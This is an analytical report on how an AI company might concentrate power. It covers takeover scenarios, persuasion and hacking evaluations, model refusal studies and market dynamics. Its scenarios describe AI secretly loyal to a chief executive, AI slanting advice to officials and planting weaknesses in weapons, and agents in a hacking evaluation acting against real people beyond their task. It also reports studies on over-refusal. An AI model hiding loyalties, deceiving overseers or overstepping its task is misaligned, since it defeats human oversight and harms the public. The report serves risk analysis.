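Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields most useful for seizing power, including weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion, hacking and the control of robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. AI that could do all of this would count as AGI under most definitions, though it might fall well short of superintelligence. When their paper came out in April 2025, they considered such AI far more advanced than any that existed.

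No single route needs everything on the list. Replacing officials and soldiers takes the most general AI. A private army is nearly as demanding, since AI would have to design, build and operate the weapons with almost no human help. A hidden loyalty could begin with AI good enough at AI research to do the work without engineers. The loyalty would give a company leader power over the state only if the government and armed forces then came to depend on that company's AI.

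Hacking needs the narrowest skills, but the damage a hacker can do depends on what the target has automated. Davidson and colleagues say that today's armed forces are vulnerable to cyberattacks but do not use autonomous weapons widely enough for hacking to enable a coup. Better hacking alone would therefore not make a coup possible.

They also argue that AI would not have to replace a whole army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. These coups are a weaker precedent for a company. Soldiers may stand aside for a general who seems to have won, but they have less reason to accept the head of a technology company as their ruler. A company head would probably need more force, or a politician to act for them.

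The size of an AI workforce matters as well as its skill. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, and that each might do a month's thinking in a day. But if every copy needed human help with the same kind of task, the people who could provide it would still limit what the company could do, and they could refuse to help.

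### Elections that no longer decide anything

A company might gain power gradually, without seizing it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she worries more than Davidson does about this route, in which elections continue but no longer affect the decisions that matter. In her example, political parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the largest state payments. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe.

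This route depends more on money and information than on force. Most governments need productive citizens to tax, and workers can strike. A government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect or oppress their people. Norway is rich in oil but is still a healthy democracy. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would be good news for today's democracies. Another is that, by Hadshar's figures, Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with roughly 70% for the Gulf states and 90% for Equatorial Guinea. If the share is what matters, democracy could be at risk in an economy that runs almost entirely on AI, even with strong institutions.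 There are too few cases here to tell which explanation is right.

The gradual route requires very capable AI, but not an intelligence explosion. Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history. Her argument depends mainly on AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all human work.

The gradual route also might not produce a Hyperpower. Several companies could share this influence with politicians and the owners of chip factories, forming an oligarchy whose members could still check one another. To become a Hyperpower, one company would have to defeat or absorb the others. Until then, the gradual route leads at most to something like the weaker outcome.

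### A chief executive's quiet takeover

Written scenarios describe how these pieces could fit together. One of the most detailed is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025 for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about the arrival of superintelligence.

Kastner's story begins in July 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI already does most of its AI research. The chief executive expects the government to take control of the company soon and wants to prevent it. He has a private, unmonitored version of the AI that never refuses a request, so he can plan without involving an engineer. In August he orders it to make the company's future AI secretly loyal to him. A few compliant employees give him the access he still lacks after he lies to them about what it is for.

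The President then sets up an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access, but the AI it supervises is already working for the chief executive. In early 2028 the AI helps persuade the government to combine all American AI projects to stay ahead of China. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to take compute from OpenBrain's rivals. Their leaders are suspicious and demand to test OpenBrain's AI, but it is now too capable for them to catch.

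Later that year the AI spreads through the economy and the government, and it leaves hidden weaknesses in the military's autonomous weapons. A politician close to the chief executive wins the presidential election and makes him an adviser. The chief executive could use the weapons to stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until the President is a figurehead and China negotiates with the chief executive first.

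The story rests on four assumptions that AI Futures Project sets out at the start:

- Developers can give AI the goals they intend.
- Nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

The first two are in tension, as Kastner acknowledges, because developers who can't check an AI's goals can't be sure they have given it the right ones. OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals, but by then AI research is moving very fast.

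The early part of the story, up to August 2027, is the most informative. The chief executive has to get past ordinary obstacles, such as access controls, monitoring and the people who run them. He succeeds because the company set up its monitoring mainly to catch spies and hackers, and gave him too many permissions. Real companies could check whether they have the same weaknesses. From 2028 on, the AI outwits everyone who might stop it, including auditors, officials and voters. Kastner assumes that superintelligence could do this, so the story is not evidence that it could.

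The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become world dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. That range includes nonplus's figure of about 8% for AI company leaders, but the agreement is weak evidence because both rest on judgement. The guesses cover every way this could happen, so any single detailed scenario is much less likely.

### A government project and a European standoff

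Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile includes a shorter scenario. In 2029 the fictional company Apex AI builds AI that matches human scientists at AI research. Its competitors are only months behind. The government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

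By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The President wants to block a merger between Apex and another company that would give the combined firm 60% of the compute used for American AI. He drops the idea after the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would be disastrous. Nobody notices that the AI behind the council's work subtly favours Apex. By 2035, executives at the two companies could take over openly, but they already get the decisions they want.

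The American economy triples during the scenario. If that growth began in 2029, it would average about 20% a year, many times the current US rate. With slower growth, AI companies might not provide most of the government's revenue by 2032, and the President would have less reason to fear confronting them.

In both stories, the government does much to eliminate competition. OpenBrain gets its rivals' compute through a presidential order, and Apex gains its position through a national project, so neither company has to buy up the world's chips or sabotage anyone's data centre. Fear of China pushes the government to centralise AI development, and a company that already has the best AI is well placed to run the centralised project. Davidson and colleagues recommend against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, partly because several independent developers could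 monitor each other's systems.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example without AGI. The European think tank wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, to help officials test their policies. In "Big AI", five American companies dominate the market with AI agents that can do long tasks but still need human supervision. The companies also control cloud services and office software, and the US government has restricted powerful open-weight models.

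In the ending called "Silicon blackmail", Europe tightens its enforcement of digital regulation. Two of the five American companies suspend their operations there, and the other three hint that they might leave too. The European Commission refuses to give in, more services go offline, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running. In the other ending, the companies can't hurt Europe this way because it can buy a competitive model from a European company. One American company leaves, four stay, and their lobbying fails.

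"Silicon blackmail" is a plausible scenario about market power, but it does not describe a Hyperpower. Several companies, backed by the American government, threaten a foreign authority at the same time. Nothing in the scenario suggests that one of them could defy Washington.

In the "Take-off" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, AGI arrives without one company becoming dominant. An American developer releases an open model at the end of 2027 and calls it AGI, although its best internal AI is five months ahead. A Chinese rival publishes competing models two days later. Both companies later build superintelligence, and the Chinese company releases some of its versions openly. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations, and no single company controls all of these systems.

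The table shows where each story first needs AGI or something close to it.

| Story | Where it first needs AGI or something close | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's private army | When AI and robots replace the company's staff | Workers can reveal the plan or refuse to build weapons |
| Elections that no longer decide anything | When AI does most paid work | People can still strike, and the state needs their taxes |
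| Kastner's quiet takeover | In 2028, when AI outwits auditors and spreads through government. The plot starts earlier, with AI that does most AI research | The chief executive has to ask engineers for help, and outsiders have a better chance of catching him |
| Apex AI | By 2032, when AI replaces many workers. The story starts with AI that matches human AI researchers | The government depends much less on Apex for money and advice |
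| Silicon blackmail | Never | The story still works, unless Europe has another supplier |
| Take-off | In late 2027, when a company says it has reached AGI | Progress is slower, but no company dominates in either case |

### What a scenario can show

A careful scenario can show that a series of events is at least coherent. Kastner's story, for example, shows how a takeover might not need tanks in the streets. Scenarios can also reveal weak points, such as a chief executive who can bypass his own company's security, or a government whose only source of advice on an AI company is that company's AI.

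Arguments and scenarios cannot show how likely AI is to replace human cooperation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step does not establish the others. For example, evidence that a model can hack a network would support one step of a takeover, but it would not show that soldiers would then obey the hacker.

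The number of steps is itself a reason to doubt such a plot. If a plot has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it has about an 11% chance of succeeding. Each added detail makes a story less likely, even though it also makes the story more vivid and easier to believe.

Davidson and colleagues' partial answer is that success at one step can make others easier. AI that openly obeys a chief executive could help him create hidden loyalties, and secretly loyal AI could do its best work only for him. In the invented example, if getting through the first five steps raised the chance of each later step to 95%, the plot would succeed about 25% of the time. Many routes may also lead to the same result. But failures can be linked as well. A single leak could wreck every remaining step, and a scandal at one company could lead governments to inspect the others.

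### Objections from the physical world and from people

AI's ability to think much faster than people does not speed up the delivery of steel or concrete. Davidson and colleagues reply that one company's AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then build the weapons. The claim about robots is hard to reconcile with Forethought's own estimate that factories and robots would take about a year to double in number soon after AGI. The physical bottleneck is therefore a strong objection to the private army scenario, but a weaker one to the hidden loyalties scenario, because there the state would build the weapons itself.

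Armed forces are often slow to buy new technology, which could also delay their adoption of AI with hidden loyalties. Hadshar does not find this reassuring. She told 80,000 Hours that an army that adopts AI slowly may not learn how to vet it, and may then rush to adopt it when a rival seems to be getting ahead. She conceded that manual work could stay hard to automate for some time. People who do it might gain bargaining power for a while, which could give societies a chance to strengthen their institutions.

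Insiders could also expose a plot. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to replace the people who might talk, but those people could still talk before then, and mass dismissals from a company's research and security teams would attract attention. In Kastner's story, even the chief executive needs help from a few employees. AI Futures Project considers in a note to the story whether a group might succeed more easily than one person. A group would have more access and leave fewer potential whistleblowers outside the plot, although powerful AI might make human allies unnecessary.

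Whistleblowers are therefore most useful before AI takes over most of a company's research, while people still understand how its systems work. They also need someone to listen, and in "Take-off" a whistleblower goes public and a smear campaign follows.

Someone plotting to seize power with AI cannot check the AI's goals any better than anyone else can. AI Futures Project points out that, to an outsider, AI that serves the chief executive looks the same as AI that is using him and will later turn on him. This risk might deter a cautious person, but it may not deter someone who wants to rule the world, because he may be unable to imagine being wrong.

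The broadest objection is that almost nobody wants one company or leader to control superintelligence. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, pressed her on why voters, rich people and rival companies would not work together to prevent it. Qureshi summarises Hadshar as warning that laws and elections could formally remain but become ineffective. Events might move too fast for people to organise, and AI advisers might mislead them, although experiments are needed to show how well AI persuades people.

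Hadshar also told 80,000 Hours that wealthy people might accept a large payment without noticing that they were giving up power permanently. But she agreed that if they could easily see what was happening, and had no more urgent worries, they would fight it hard. Her gradual route therefore depends on most people failing to recognise it in time, as does Kastner's takeover, whereas a private army would be much easier to notice.

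## Experiments on persuasion, hacking and willingness to help

The takeover scenarios assume that AI can mislead the public, break into defended systems and obey someone who wants to seize power. Researchers have tested a modest version of each ability in existing models, but usually in conditions much easier than a would-be Hyperpower would face.

### Changing minds in a paid chat

The largest persuasion trials come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 language models, in trials covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. In the treatment group, the AI argued for a particular position,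 while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

A typical chat lasted nine minutes and shifted opinion by about 9 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

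The models persuaded best when they packed a conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate. On average, 16% of their claims were inaccurate, rising to 30% in the most persuasive conditions. The false claims were probably a by-product of these methods, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

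Models trained with ten times as much compute were only 1.6 points more persuasive. Extra training in persuasion raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A company that wanted to sway the public could therefore expect rivals, campaigners and foreign governments to have persuasive AI too.

### AI against champion debaters

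*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which the 2025 trials had not done. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

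The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

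The AI's main advantage was probably speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The experiments tested only text, and this advantage might shrink in a spoken conversation or meeting, where nobody can take in 300 words at a glance.

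AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither still had a detectable effect on donations. A company that relied on persuasion would have to keep persuading people, or time its campaign for just before a vote.

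### Why a shift in a chat is not a shift in votes

Someone whose support for a policy rises from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale still disagrees with it, so a 10-point shift does not mean that 10% of people change their vote. Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move than opinions about obscure policies. In a US experiment with more than 2,000 adults, a chat with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved preferences by only a couple of points, Scientific American reported. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect in a real election is unclear, according to Nature Asia.

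Changing people's opinions may also do little to change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, with 9,950 responses, a chat with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The AI mainly got existing supporters of the cause to sign. That could still help a company with many sympathisers who rarely act, but signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and participants were again paid to chat.

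The best evidence about ordinary use comes from an eight-week field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. With some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, some of whom also had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

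Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and the single open chat moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open chat would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and the quiet campaign by about 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

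The quiet campaign had so little effect partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did see one didn't change their views much either, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a whole conversation. Users also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but would also be easier to catch.

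Velez and colleagues tested only one restrained instruction on one issue, though. A determined company could train its model to persuade, steer users towards biased sources or slant answers on many subjects at once. Even one point might decide a close election. A company might also gain more by persuading a few dozen officials than millions of voters, and none of these trials tested AI on officials.

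So persuasion does not require AGI. Today's models could help a company win some policy fights, which would move it towards the weaker outcome. But the trials give little reason to think persuasion alone could stop a government from overruling a company, especially if the government and rival companies can use AI to argue back.

### Breaking into simulated networks

Hacking ability has improved much faster than persuasion. The AI Security Institute measures a model's hacking ability by the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, solving almost everything in the test, whose longest task would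 take an expert 12 hours.

GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in a wider set of 95, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The older GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%.

These tasks test skills separately, but a real attack has many stages. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. The table gives the best results reported for each range.

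| Range | The simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended; the attack takes 32 steps | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that this version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a later version in 6 of 10. A company could therefore have internal access to a model that is noticeably better at hacking than the version outsiders last tested.

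The institute published the Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still a large advance, because eight months earlier the best model finished a much easier simulated network in fewer than a third of its runs.

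Company claims about hacking deserve more caution, because a company can gain attention by describing its model as dangerous. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it treated the model as so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many tests. The institute's tests confirm that both models were strong, so the sceptics' point is mainly evidence that Anthropic's model was not unique.

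Rivals will probably have similar hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks this ability increasingly emerges without special training as models get better at programming and working independently. If so, models can become strong hackers before AGI, but this will tend to happen at every company whose general models are good enough. The company that a Hyperpower most wants to attack would then also have some of the best AI for defending itself.

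### Could AI shut down a rival's data centres?

None of these results comes close to showing that a company could disable a competitor's data centres. The attacker would first have to get into a network defended by a professional security team. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in July that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had stronger controls, but it still had nobody to notice an intruder and shut it out.

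After breaking in, the attacker would still have to disable enough of the company's data centres at about the same time and keep them out of action. A frontier company uses many data centres, often run by several cloud providers. If the attack damaged only software, engineers might restore the systems from backups within days or weeks. Physical damage could last longer, but the published range results do not measure how much damage a model could do or how long repairs would take.

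A short outage could still matter during an intelligence explosion, when losing a month would set a rival back much further than it would today. The attacker would then need to avoid identification for only a few weeks, or be strong enough by the end of them that being identified wouldn't matter.

Real attacks in 2026 mostly exploit old weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited a new weakness, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Such attacks are more worrying for a hospital with outdated computers than for a frontier company with a large security budget. However, a senior NCSC official argued in September that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can, as reported by Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers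 much more than defenders*.

The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement, the nearest thing to an official forecast, warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency also responded to the Zero Energy result on the day it came out. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, also from the NCSC, describes frontier models' progress as changing the risk for every organisation. Neither warning predicts that one AI company could shut down another.

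### Which requests models refuse

An AI's skill at persuasion and hacking is useful to someone plotting a takeover only if the AI agrees to help. Few researchers have tested whether models would agree. The most relevant study is *PowerBench* (2026) by Martorell, Brau and colleagues, who know of no earlier evaluation of how models respond when people ask for help gaining power or taking it from others.

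The researchers sent 576 such requests to 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. In some requests, the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, the user wanted someone else to lose power, or wanted to take that person's power. For comparison, the researchers added 192 requests unrelated to power that a cautious model might still refuse, such as one for very dark fiction. Another AI system judged the answers, and an answer counted as a refusal only if it gave no significant help.

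The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power harmlessly, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else and 23.6% of requests to take someone's power. They refused 20.3% of the comparison requests. Some models refused almost nothing, while the strictest refused about a third of all requests.

Refusals depended heavily on who would lose power. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. This difference is in the right direction for preventing a takeover, but the models still gave significant help with more than half of the requests aimed at a society.

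Who was asking made less difference. Models refused users who already dominated their field slightly more often than newcomers across all power-related requests combined, but there was no clear difference within any single type of request. Models were a little more willing to help take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, and each model refused more in some languages than in others. Someone who met a refusal could therefore change such details and try again.

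When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that the models would refuse requests to take power roughly doubled. This could matter in a company with an AI workforce, where most instructions might come from other AI systems. However, Martorell and colleagues point out that an agent could avoid the higher odds of refusal by pretending to be human.

PowerBench does not test whether models would help with a coup. Its requests mention no illegal or harmful methods, and many describe ordinary ambition, so helping is often reasonable. Models would probably help less with an openly criminal request. PowerBench also recorded only the first answer, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a persistent user might get more help.

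A model can also refuse often without distinguishing right from wrong. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether 18 model versions from seven families would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They recognised what was wrong with the rule in more than half of all cases, but usually refused anyway.

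The two studies used different requests and different judges, so their refusal rates are not directly comparable. But together the studies suggest that models may react more strongly to rule-breaking than to the concentration of power. That would help a leader who takes power through steps that look legal and then makes the rules himself, because his opponents would be the ones asking models for help to break those rules.

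### What about the versions used inside a company?

Public refusal rates are very weak evidence of what a company's own leaders could get a model to do, because a developer can remove external safeguards or train a version that refuses less. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute reports testing the GPT-6 models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, and stresses that the results do not apply to public versions with those safeguards on. The unrestricted version is the relevant one for the Hyperpower scenario because a chief executive may have access to it.

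Companies' written rules prohibit models from helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, but neither refusal study tested whether an internal version would follow such a rule when the order came from the company's leadership. A useful experiment would give an internal model an improper order that appeared to come from the chief executive, then check whether the model refused, whether it could be retrained to comply, and whether anyone else in the company found out.

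That last check may matter most, because a model's refusal is a weak safeguard if one person can order a more compliant version. The safeguard is much stronger if he needs the cooperation of several people who know what he is asking for.

### Why nobody can test a takeover

Today's AI can out-argue a champion debater in a text chat and break into a simulated network, and it often helps people who want more power. A company whose AI does all three may still not be able to combine them. The persuasion trials used conversations of about ten minutes with strangers, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took about five hours. A takeover would require a plan that keeps working for months while rivals, journalists and officials respond to it.

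Using one ability could make another less effective. If a company hacked a rival and investigators traced the attack, officials would be much less likely to trust advice from the company's AI. A model that is good at both hacking and persuasion might still use one when doing so would undermine the other. An experiment that scores each ability separately cannot detect this problem.

Researchers could test more of the combination. They could have AI attack a network while a real security team defends it, or run a long exercise with officials in which some of their AI advisers secretly work for a company. But the officials would know it was an exercise, and nobody would risk losing a job, an election or a data centre.

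No ethical researcher could run a realistic test of a takeover, because it would have to deceive real officials and attack systems that people depend on. Even much narrower tests can harm people. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor them in real time.

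## Market power observed today

A company could try to get rid of its competitors without hacking them. It could overcharge customers who have no real choice, keep its best model from some of them, move into the businesses of firms that build on its models, or tie up the chips that every developer needs. None of these methods requires AGI, so if they work, there should already be signs of them in the AI market.

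Market figures show who is ahead, who makes money and how easily customers leave. But they come from a period when AI research still depends heavily on people, so they can't rule out a sudden lead once AI does most of that research.

### Why some customers need the best model

In an April 2026 Noahpinion post, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, the economics blogger Noah Smith gave a reason to expect huge profits at the top of the market. He starts with cybersecurity. If attackers use a very powerful model, defenders need one at least as good, and vice versa, so neither side can risk falling behind. Smith expects similar arms races in algorithmic trading, litigation, fraud prevention and advertising.

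Suppose, for example, that two companies are fighting over $100 million in a lawsuit, and each has a 50% chance of winning if their AI models are equally good. A slightly better model would raise a company's chance to 52% and cost $1 million more. The table shows what one company can expect to end up with, in millions of dollars.

| | Opponent uses the cheaper model | Opponent buys the better model |
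|---|---|---|
| Company uses the cheaper model | 50 | 48 |
| Company buys the better model | 51 | 49 |

Buying the better model leaves the company $1 million better off whatever its opponent does. Both sides therefore buy it and expect $49 million each, instead of the $50 million each would expect if both used the cheaper one. The seller collects $2 million, and the odds don't change. Either side would pay at most $2 million for the better model, which is its 2% edge times the $100 million at stake.

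The seller can charge this much only while its model is clearly better than its rivals'. If two companies sold models that gave the same advantage, buyers could play them off against each other, and the extra price would shrink towards zero. Smith's argument also covers only part of the market, because most work isn't done against an opponent. Someone who wants a long report summarised can use a cheaper model, whatever anyone else is using.

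Smith himself was unsure. A few months earlier, he had wondered whether AI would become a vital business with low margins, like airlines or solar power, and he still thought this could happen if progress slowed and followers caught up. He also saw Anthropic and OpenAI pulling ahead, so even his pessimistic case had two winners.

Anthropic's prices suggest that it was charging far less than it could have. For Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that prompted Smith's post, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, according to *Project Glasswing*. That was five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to the guide site Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. A bank that had Mythos Preview read a billion tokens of code and write 100 million would pay $37,500, compared with $7,500 for Opus. If a break-in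 would cost the bank $100 million, the extra $30,000 is worth paying as long as it makes a break-in at least 0.03 percentage points less likely.

Many banks would surely have paid much more, but Anthropic offered its partners free usage, perhaps for safety reasons, to win customers, or both. By September it was selling a newer public model, Claude Fable 5.1, for $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to another guide site, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

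### Who got to use Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to use it to find and fix security flaws before attackers got an equally capable model. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

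The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion was sensible, but Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations met it.

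Many who wanted access to the model did not get it. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that the early users were mostly American companies and that the European Union had no access. Retail Banker International reported that several large US banks got the model while Anthropic was still preparing access for European banks. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quoted a vice chair of the Federal Reserve as saying that even in the United States, banks of all sizes worried about whether they would get it. An AI company that gives access to only some firms in an industry can affect which firms win, even if it only means to improve security.

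Anthropic soon lost the final say over who could use its models. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The company disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day.

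Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos were among the organisations that kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Nordqvist (2026) in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, the government did not publicly explain how it chose them.

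By then, many partners were using Mythos Preview to write security patches and check new software before release. A security team that relies on a model for this work is in trouble if it suddenly loses access. But the partners depended as much on the US government as on Anthropic, and they had an alternative. Schaefer reported that OpenAI was expanding access in the EU while Anthropic was holding back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

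Anthropic also did not use the model to weaken its competitors. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the launch partners, and Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The case shows that a frontier company can decide, for a while, who gets an important capability. It would be more worrying if a company kept such a model from rivals for years, or gave it only to firms that agreed not to buy from those rivals.

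### When the supplier becomes a competitor

Thousands of firms build products on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of them now have a supplier that sells similar products. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (June 2026) described how Anthropic's tools for particular industries threatened firms that had built tools on its models. Anthropic has since told investors that it may compete with such firms from "time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

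A supplier has an advantage over customers it competes with because it gets the model at cost and can use a better version than the one it sells. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* (Will Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling companies their most advanced AI technology?) summarises The Information's August 2026 reporting on this problem. Anthropic deliberately weakened its Fable model at cybersecurity tasks for outside users, but neither it nor OpenAI has to weaken the models in its own products. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic might keep its best technology for itself.

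Companies also have safety reasons to withhold their best models. The Trump administration has pressed both companies to release some new models in stages, with individual approval for each customer. They also worry about distillation, or copying a model by training on its outputs. So if a company stopped selling its best model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it wanted to prevent misuse or get rid of competitors. 龙 adds that Anthropic would face a major antitrust investigation if it restricted its rivals this way.

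Some of Anthropic's customers, including the design company Canva, now compete with it. Others, such as Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and the coding company Cursor, have started training their own models to protect themselves.

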